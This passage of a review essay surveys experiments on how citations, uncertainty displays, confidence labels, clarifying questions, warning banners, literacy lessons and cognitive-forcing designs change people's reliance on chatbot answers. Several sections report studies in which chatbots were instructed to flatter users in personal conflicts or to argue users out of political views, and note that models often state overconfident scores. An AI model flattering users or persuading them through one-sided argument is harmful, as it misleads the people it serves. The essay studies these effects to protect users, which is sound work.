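If people rarely open sources, a citation may reassure them whether or not it supports the answer. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*. In March 2024, 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten of their own questions through a website and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Some saw answers with no citations, and others saw answers with one or five. For some of those shown citations, the researchers replaced the relevant links with random ones from other participants' questions, so an answer about the distance to the Moon might cite a page about office software.

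Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant.

Ding and colleagues report that even random citations raised trust, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a regression in the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, citations added 0.39 points to trust ratings, and making them random took away 0.27. Trust was therefore only about 0.13 points higher with random citations than with none. By a rough calculation, a difference this small could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treated each person's ten ratings as independent, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

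Participants could see a link's address by moving the mouse over the citation, and they did so for about 10% of the cited answers. They had less trust in the answers they checked, but people who already doubted an answer had more reason to check it, so this doesn't show that checking lowered their trust. Checked answers with random citations scored 7.55, which wasn't significantly different from answers with no citations. Finding a random link didn't noticeably reduce a participant's trust in later answers.

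The researchers didn't record which answers were right or whether anyone acted on them, so the experiment can't show whether citations helped people reject mistakes.

### Marking uncertainty in the whole answer, its arguments or its words

A chatbot could instead show how sure the model is of each part of its answer. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, compared three ways of doing this with 192 Americans, 48 in each of four groups. Participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions with the help of prepared answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. They could open links in the answer or search Google. All groups saw the same answers, but with different displays:

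- No display: the answer had no uncertainty information.
- Whole answer: a bar showed one uncertainty score for the entire response.
- Relations: a diagram linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own score.
- Single words: red shading marked words to which the model had given a low probability.

| Display | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
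| None | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 points |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 points |
| Relations | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 points |
| Single words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 points |

None of the displays passed the test. Shading single words raised overall agreement from 67.4% to 73.0% (odds ratio 1.62), but by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. The gap between agreement with right answers and agreement with wrong ones looks narrower for the whole-answer score, but it didn't differ significantly between displays. Participants' accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, with no significant differences.

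The relations diagram mainly reduced checking. People who saw it opened links for 32% of the answers and searched the web for 25%, compared with 56% and 34% in the group with no display. They may have treated the diagram as a substitute for checking. Checking less did no visible harm to their accuracy, but the questions were so hard that checking often didn't help. One participant described carefully verifying answers through web searches but got only half of the questions right.

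The whole-answer score and the diagram both made people less sure of their own final answers. On a 5-point scale, average confidence fell from 4.25 to 4.09 with the score (d = 0.23) and to 3.96 with the diagram (d = 0.40). Confidence in the AI's answers, which the displays were meant to lower, didn't change significantly.

These results may depend as much on the quality of the scores as on their level of detail. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately used the kind of scores current models produce, which are often too confident. Word probabilities also don't directly measure truth, since a model can give "physician" a low probability just because "doctor" would fit equally well. The displays also differed in form, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of detail. Some people found the shaded words useful for deciding what to check, but others called them "visual noise".

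### Confidence labels and percentages

Users can read simpler labels at a glance. In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested several such features, which they call factuality indicators, on 5,151 American AI users. Each person saw a screenshot of one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, solving a physics problem or taking a blood pressure drug. Half the versions were wrong. The wrong medical answer, for example, gave a starting dose of 500 mg instead of 100 mg. The answer came with a high or low confidence label, a percentage (85% or 30%), source icons, source icons plus a sentence expressing confidence or doubt, or no indicator.

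The researchers labeled answers as high or low confidence without regard to whether they were right. On a 5-point scale of perceived accuracy, answers labeled high confidence scored 3.77 and those labeled low confidence scored 3.62. The difference between right and wrong answers was almost the same (3.78 against 3.63), so people's judgments depended about as much on an uninformative label as on the content of the answer. The experiment can't show whether an accurate label would have helped.

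The type of indicator had only a small effect on trust. The simple confidence label and the source icons each led to slightly more trust than percentages did (d = 0.13 and 0.16). These differences disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right and no longer needed an indicator, but in ordinary use people often never find out. The researchers measured ratings and intentions to use the chatbot, but not whether people followed its answers.

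Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight regular AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence percentage meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or the share that came from the cited source. One thought that high confidence meant the AI had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. The percentage may lead someone who reads it that way to check less, even if it is accurate.

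### Training a model to report its own uncertainty

Better displays won't help much if the scores behind them are poor. In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) trained models to give confidence scores that match how consistently they answer a question. The feedback is "metacognitive" (about monitoring one's own thinking) in that the training also rewards a model for predicting how good its confidence scores are.

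1. The model writes several answers to the same question and puts a confidence score on each sentence.
2. The training program estimates the model's underlying confidence in each sentence from its consistency with the other answers, much as Liu and Cohan did in their study of hedges.
3. Each answer earns a reward for stated scores that are close to these estimates. It also earns rewards for being correct, for scores that match its actual accuracy, and for following the required format.
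4. The model predicts what share of its scores are close to the estimates, and the program compares the prediction with the actual share.
5. Training makes answers with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely. If an answer's scores match the estimates better than average, the program gives that part of its reward extra weight, depending on how accurate the prediction in step 4 was.

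The weight is:

Weight = 2 − (predicted share − actual share)²

Suppose three of an answer's four scores are close to the estimates, so the actual share is 0.75. If the model predicted a share of 0.55, the weight is 2 − 0.04 = 1.96. If it predicted 0.05, the weight is 2 − 0.49 = 1.51. The model therefore learns most from answers with good confidence scores and an accurate prediction of how good those scores were.

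A second model then rewrites the answer, replacing the scores with hedges. Developers can change the style of the hedges for different readers without repeating the training.

A score from 0 to 1, averaged over ten sets of questions, measured how well the models' stated confidence matched their underlying confidence. Training raised it from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B. Without the extra weight for accurate predictions, the same training produced scores of 0.77 and 0.51. The scores were nearly unchanged, at 0.82 and 0.83, after the rewriting step turned the numbers into verbal hedges. The models' accuracy didn't fall, and Llama's rose from 31% to 41%.

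A consistent model can still be wrong, so the researchers also calculated a Brier score, which measures how well underlying confidence matched accuracy (lower is better). The score improved for both models, but Llama's was better without the extra weight (0.20) than with it (0.26).

Participants only judged the wording. They preferred the new hedges to those from an earlier training method about 96% of the time, on qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness. Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the hedges helped anyone reject wrong answers. Steyvers and colleagues' estimates suggest that matching the wording to a model's confidence would help readers tell right answers from wrong ones, but an experiment would have to confirm this for models trained this way.

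### Clarifying questions

A chatbot can also ask for missing information before it answers. This seems especially useful when people ask about quarrels. ChatGPT, for example, might have asked Connor Frame what his friends had said. But people who answer a chatbot's questions may also feel that it understands them, and so be less careful with its answer.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 180 people who made everyday choices, such as buying a smart lock or renting an apartment. Each choice came with three firm requirements. For half of the participants, the assistant asked two questions about their preferences before giving an answer that matched their replies. The others got an immediate answer based on randomly chosen preferences. Everyone saw one answer that met all the requirements and two that each broke one. For example, the assistant might ask whether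 the user wanted to install the smart lock themselves, then recommend one that suited their reply but would arrive after the deadline.

| | Accepted unchanged when it met the requirements | Accepted unchanged when it broke one | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 61% | 39% | 22 points |
| Two questions first | 76% | 52% | 24 points |

Clarifying questions failed the test because people accepted more flawed answers as well as more good ones. They also spent less time reading the answers (an average of 55 seconds, compared with 81), although they didn't report more trust in the assistant. They did report more satisfaction and a stronger sense that it understood what they wanted.

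Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because an answer that fits someone's preferences is better. People who got random preferences had another reason to ask for changes. The experiment can't separate the benefit of a better fit from the effect of having answered questions.

Attention also seems to have mattered within the group that answered questions. People accepted 60% of the flawed answers when the mistake was in a part the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. This difference could also be because the other part followed a random preference. But people were also less likely to point out the mistake in their requests for changes when it was in a part they had discussed (23%, compared with 37%). Zheng and colleagues made sure that anyone could find the mistake by comparing the answer with the list of requirements. A user asking about a quarrel has no such list,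 so they could more easily take a few good questions as a sign that the chatbot had heard both sides.

### Handing the judgment back

When a personal question has no correct answer, a developer might want the model to help users decide for themselves. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng and colleagues call a reply oracular if it supplies an interpretation, a decision or a script. An oracular reply to "Was I rude to cancel?" says whether the user was rude, while a less oracular one might ask what the other person had been expecting.

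The researchers tried two ways of making replies less oracular. The first was to add a sentence to the prompt about what the user wanted. Replies became less oracular when models were told that the user wanted to work the matter out alone, and more oracular when they were told that the user wanted a quick answer. When the models had to choose the user's goal themselves, three commercial models assumed that the user wanted a quick answer 49% to 58% of the time. Four smaller open models did so at most 8% of the time.

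The second method was direct preference optimization, a form of training that uses pairs of replies. The researchers took about 6,800 prompts that had received oracular replies and had Gemini 2.5 Pro write a less oracular reply to each. Training on these pairs made the open models more likely to produce replies like Gemini's and less likely to produce replies like the originals. This reduced oracular replies about as much as prompting did. A language model classified the replies, and its labels agreed with those of two human annotators nearly as well as the annotators agreed with each other.

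Then 200 people compared the original models' replies with the retrained models' replies. They said they would rather have the originals in the moment, but judged the retrained models' replies better for helping them "develop their own interpretation". Participants in Naveed and Fain's experiment similarly gave lower ratings to a model that put accuracy ahead of agreement.

Because of these preferences, a company that retrained its model to leave judgments to users could gradually undo the change by continuing ordinary preference training. To prevent this, it would need to ask raters a different question or measure what happened to users later.

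Cheng and colleagues tested the replies but not their effect on users' decisions. Someone who gets questions instead of a verdict might think the problem through or keep asking until the chatbot takes a side.

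## Trials that warn, train or slow down users

Only developers can retrain a model, but schools, legislators and parents can change what people know about a chatbot or how they use it. Warnings are the easiest way to do this. Recent bills on the social use of AI have focused on labels that identify a chatbot as a machine.

### Banners above a flattering chatbot

Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, tested such labels on 2,610 people. Each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with GPT-4o for eight turns. The model always had instructions to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, as in the earlier live-chat experiment on quarrels. Only the banner above the chat differed:

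- No banner.
- AI label: "This chatbot is AI, not human."
- Sycophancy warning: the chatbot might "agree with and validate you even when you are wrong".
- Harm warning: the sycophancy warning, plus a statement that this behaviour had damaged people's relationships and well-being.

The table gives each banner's effect in standard deviations, compared with no banner. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals.

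| Banner | Perceived objectivity | Moral trust | Feeling in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI label | not significant | not significant | −0.05 (−0.15 to +0.06) | +0.03 (−0.08 to +0.14) |
| Sycophancy warning | −0.11 | −0.18 | −0.08 (−0.19 to +0.03) | +0.06 (−0.05 to +0.17) |
| Harm warning | −0.11 | −0.16 | −0.09 (−0.20 to +0.02) | −0.01 (−0.12 to +0.09) |

The AI label had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. Both warnings made people see the chatbot as less objective, trust it less and feel less inclined to use it again. But neither significantly changed how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends.

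The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The researchers decided in advance to count a warning as ineffective only if its confidence interval excluded an improvement of 0.15 standard deviations. For participants' feeling of being in the right, the intervals for both warnings include larger improvements than that, so the result is inconclusive by that standard. For willingness to make amends, the harm warning counted as ineffective and the sycophancy warning narrowly missed the threshold. The trial also had no group that used a chatbot that didn't flatter, so it can't show how much of the flattery's effect remained after the warnings.

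### What a small drop in perceived objectivity can show

If perceived objectivity makes people defer, lowering it should make a chatbot less influential. The warnings in the banner trial lowered perceived objectivity without reliably lowering influence, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the idea, because perceived objectivity fell by just 0.11 standard deviations. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, that would be about a sixth of a point on the 7-point scale.

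The effect to expect on influence is smaller still:

Expected change in influence = change in perceived objectivity × effect of perceived objectivity on influence

The warnings lowered perceived objectivity by 0.11 standard deviations. If losing a full standard deviation made people feel half a standard deviation less in the right, which would be a strong effect, the warnings would have reduced that feeling by about 0.06 standard deviations (0.11 × 0.5). The observed reductions of 0.08 and 0.09 are consistent with this prediction, but also with no effect. Reliably detecting a change this small would take roughly 5,000 people in each group, and this experiment had about 650.

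A clear drop in influence wouldn't have settled the question either, because the warnings also lowered trust and told people directly that they might be wrong. Any of these could have caused the drop.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work mainly by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings didn't significantly change that feeling. They cite earlier research in which flattery still affected people who recognised it as insincere. They also suggest that people may accept that a chatbot misleads others but doubt that it misleads them. The trial didn't test these explanations.

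*AI-Supported Information Seeking* provides some evidence for the claim from an experiment on ranked-choice voting (where voters put candidates in order of preference). Slanted AI search results had more effect on people who believed in the machine heuristic, but less effect on people who already trusted AI. The researchers measured both attitudes and didn't assign them at random, so other differences between people could explain either result.

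### A disclaimer that many people didn't notice

The German researchers who compared a chatbot with a scientist had first tested a disclaimer on 508 people in October 2023. Participants read correct answers about sunscreen from a chatbot called ChatAI. Some also saw a notice that the chatbot's data sources were unknown and that its information might be poor.

The disclaimer lowered perceived objectivity only slightly (Cohen's f = 0.10), below the 0.15 the researchers had set as the smallest effect of interest. Its effects on trustworthiness (0.07) and credibility (0.06) weren't significant. More than half of the participants (55%) failed a check of whether they remembered what they had read about the data sources. Excluding them didn't change the results much, so inattention probably doesn't fully explain the weak effects, although the smaller sample was less likely to reveal an effect.

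An f of 0.10 corresponds here to a d of about 0.20, so the sunscreen disclaimer reduced perceived objectivity somewhat more than the sycophancy warnings did. However, one team reported a failure and the other a shift in perception. Both results suggest that a short notice only slightly changes how objective a chatbot seems. People's existing attitudes to chatbots were much more strongly related to their objectivity ratings (f = 0.49).

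A bigger effect from the disclaimer wouldn't have been better, because the chatbot's answers were correct. The experiment measured only opinions of the chatbot and its information, so it can't show whether the disclaimer would have helped anyone reject a wrong answer.

### Warnings about political persuasion

Warnings worked better in two trials where a chatbot argued against people's views. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports that 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 and another 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5. Before the conversation, some participants read a general warning that language models can have motives beyond accuracy, that people can prompt them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side of an issue. In the second trial, a third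 group read this warning and also learned which position the model was told to argue for.

Both warnings reduced the change in people's attitudes. In the second trial, the general warning reduced it by 3.2 points on a 100-point scale, which was just short of statistical significance, and the specific warning reduced it by 3.5 points. The difference between the two was well within chance, so knowing the model's actual aim added little, perhaps because people could work it out within a few messages.

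Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut persuasion by 48%, with a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 60%. Attitudes moved by an average of 8.4 points without a warning, and the warnings reduced this by an average of about 2 points, or about a quarter. The researchers got 48% by calculating a percentage reduction for each topic or style of argument and giving more weight to the more precise results. The evidence that warnings helped is good, but the 48% figure depends on the method of averaging.

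General trust in AI fell by less than one point out of 100, which wasn't significant. This is encouraging, but the trials don't show whether people remained open to sound information, because they had no group in which a chatbot gave a balanced or accurate account. Orchinik and Rand leave that question to future research.

### Warnings that block sound information

*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* reports an experiment with 2,144 participants, each of whom held a belief that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves or that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. ChatGPT had instructions to argue for the economists' view without making anything up.

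| What people read first | Average drop in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.20 |
| The training data may favour the other party | 0.93 |
| The same, plus facts and a photograph linking OpenAI's chief executive to the other party | 0.86 |

The stronger warning reduced persuasion by 28% and lowered the share of people who gave up their misconception entirely from 34% to 22%. If the economists are right, the warning made people less likely to accept a correction they needed. A fourth group read that AI systems may still be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that people should treat them as helpful tools. This notice had no detectable effect.

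Unlike the studies that only measured perceived objectivity, this experiment used randomly assigned warnings to change people's beliefs about the model's bias, and the model's influence fell. It is the best evidence here that perceived neutrality can make a model more persuasive. But the warnings also identified the model with a political opponent. People who read the stronger warning wrote more and argued more, which suggests that they were defending their side as well as discounting a source they thought was biased.

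Orchinik and Rand's general warning, which did work, attributed a possible motive to the model, whereas the general notice in this experiment described bias as a flaw that developers were trying to fix. This may explain the different results, although the topics and models also differed.

The political trials may have succeeded where the banners failed because the chatbot was arguing against the user. People who don't want to change their minds can use a warning as a reason not to, but if the chatbot has just taken their side in a quarrel, they would have to use the warning against their own opinion. Marvel and Ju (2026), in *Inoculating citizens against sycophancy in large language models*, studied political conversations with sycophantic models. According to Ibrahim and colleagues' summary, warning labels didn't reduce the overconfidence that sycophancy caused. Since those conversations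 were also about politics, the difference seems to depend more on whether the model agrees with the user than on the topic.

### Short and long lessons

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, gave Estonian students in their last year of school eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, half of them wrong. Before the puzzles, some students spent about four minutes reading about how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it well, while the others read only a general introduction.

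| What students read | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| General introduction | 81% | 56% | 25 points |
| Lesson on workings, limits and use | 63% | 49% | 14 points |

Students followed both right and wrong answers less often, but only the drop for right answers was statistically significant. Taken at face value, these results mean the lesson made students more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes.

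But only 36 students took part. By a rough calculation from the published figures, the data are compatible with anything from 27 points less reliance on wrong answers to 13 points more, so the experiment can't rule out a useful effect. Puppart and Aru mention an earlier five-minute text by Morrill and Noetel that reduced both kinds of mistake. The students who read the lesson didn't feel significantly better informed about ChatGPT's limitations than the other group, so they may not have learned its main point.

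*Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI*, from the German research centre TRR 318, describes two experiments by Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau in which people classified images with advice from an AI that became less accurate over time. Encouraging people to distrust the AI didn't improve their performance and tended to make it worse.

Longer or more specific teaching looks more promising. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports a 116-pupil trial of a two-hour workshop. Pupils who attended judged a chatbot's answers more accurately and scored higher on a science task. The workshop was about 30 times as long as the Estonian lesson, but the pupils and tasks also differed, so the extra time may not be why it worked.

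In another experiment, 599 people saw a short animation about using ChatGPT for health questions, a set of images on the subject, or neither. Willingness to ask it riskier health questions averaged 2.42 on a 5-point scale after the animation, 2.69 after the images and 3.12 in the group that saw neither. Willingness to ask low-risk questions didn't change. Viewers learned which questions not to ask the chatbot, which is easier than recognising a wrong answer. The researchers measured only what people intended to do.

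### Answering first, waiting or asking for advice

Someone can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still accept its answer without thinking. Cognitive forcing means designing a system so that people have to think before they can simply accept its advice. There are three common versions:

- Answering first: the person commits to an answer before seeing the machine's.
- Waiting: the advice appears after a delay.
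- Asking: the advice stays hidden until the person requests it.

Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested all three designs in 2021, before ChatGPT. The designs reduced overreliance compared with simply explaining the AI's advice, but people gave the worst ratings to those that reduced it most. The benefits were greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tried related methods with GPT-4o on 400 people. Participants answered two difficult logic questions from the American law school admission test and estimated the number of beans in two jars. They gave their own answer first, then saw advice in one of four forms and answered again.

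The first form was GPT-4o's ordinary answer. The second added a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the user's situation. The third highlighted words that the model had given a low probability. In the fourth, the model argued for its answer without stating it, so participants had to work out the conclusion themselves. The table covers logic questions on which the participant's first answer differed from the model's.

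| Form of advice | Followed when right | Followed when wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Answer left unstated | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

The reminder was the only method that significantly improved the balance between following right answers and following wrong ones. It is surprising that a single sentence did better than more elaborate methods, given how little the sunscreen disclaimer achieved. But the result comes from two logic questions, and the reminder brought no such improvement in the jar task. It also didn't significantly raise the number of correct final answers. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore a reminder that appears under every answer.

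Leaving the answer unstated made people rely less on bad advice. In the jar task, where the model left out its final calculation, the share of people who moved at all toward harmful advice fell from 85% to 57%. But the share who moved toward helpful advice fell almost as much, from 91% to 67%. People also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to the time they took to make their own estimate. They rated all three methods as less helpful than the ordinary answer.

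Answering first wasn't enough to keep people from switching to the wrong option, which those who saw the ordinary answer still did more than half the time. This experiment can't show how much answering first helps, because everyone did it. On the logic questions, people's confidence also rose more when they made the wrong choice about whether to follow the model than when they made the right one.

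Answering first is also risky with a sycophantic chatbot, which may agree with whatever answer the user types in. Someone asking about a quarrel can avoid this by writing down their own verdict without showing it to the chatbot.

People may also need a reason to make the effort. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which the model usually got the questions wrong. People with access to it answered 9% of the questions correctly, while people without it answered 27% correctly. Paying participants for accuracy raised the score of those with access only to 16%. Some who would have been right on their own asked the AI and ended up wrong, so showing advice only on request offers little protection if people request it anyway.

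Delays and extra steps also interrupt work such as writing, where people want to keep going. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) tested a less disruptive method, telling people about values the AI might have, and found that they then relied on it less. This fits the idea that apparent neutrality encourages reliance, but a piece of writing has no single correct version, so the result doesn't show whether people rejected the right suggestions.

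### Feedback on past accuracy

Warnings and delays prompt people to be careful, but don't show them how often the model is wrong. The equivalent of instrument calibration would be to tell people how often the chatbot has been right on questions like theirs. In their 2025 paper on overreliance, Ibrahim and colleagues propose plain summaries of a model's expected performance. They note that a score of 85% on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, means little to an ordinary user. They didn't test whether such summaries change what people do.

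The closest experimental evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who gave people feedback after each conversation. The feedback made people less likely to accept a wrong answer from a model with a bad record, but more likely to accept one from a model with a good record. People were adjusting their reliance to the model's record, as calibration should allow, but people can't tell from a good record which of a model's answers are wrong. Feedback probably looks worse in this experiment than it would in ordinary use, because the last answer was always wrong, whereas a model with a good record would usually be right.

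A record of an AI's performance is more useful if it shows where the errors are. Puppart and Aru cite a 2021 experiment by Chiang and Yin in which a short text explaining that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar data significantly reduced overreliance.

Telling users a model's accuracy on each type of question can help them more than telling them only its overall accuracy. For example, a hypothetical user asks 100 questions and would get 70% of them right on her own, whatever the subject. The model is right on 95% of her 60 factual questions but only 50% of the other 40, so it gets 57 + 20 = 77 right. If she knows only its overall accuracy, her best policy is to follow it every time. If she knows both rates, she can follow it on the factual questions and rely on herself for the rest, which gives her 57 + 28 = 85 correct answers.

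To publish such rates, a developer needs questions with known answers. For quarrels, the nearest substitute is a set of cases that a community has judged, like the Reddit posts that Cheng and colleagues used. When someone asks whether they were rude to a friend, a chatbot could show how often it sides with people the community judged to be in the wrong. That would be much more informative than a general notice that AI can make mistakes.
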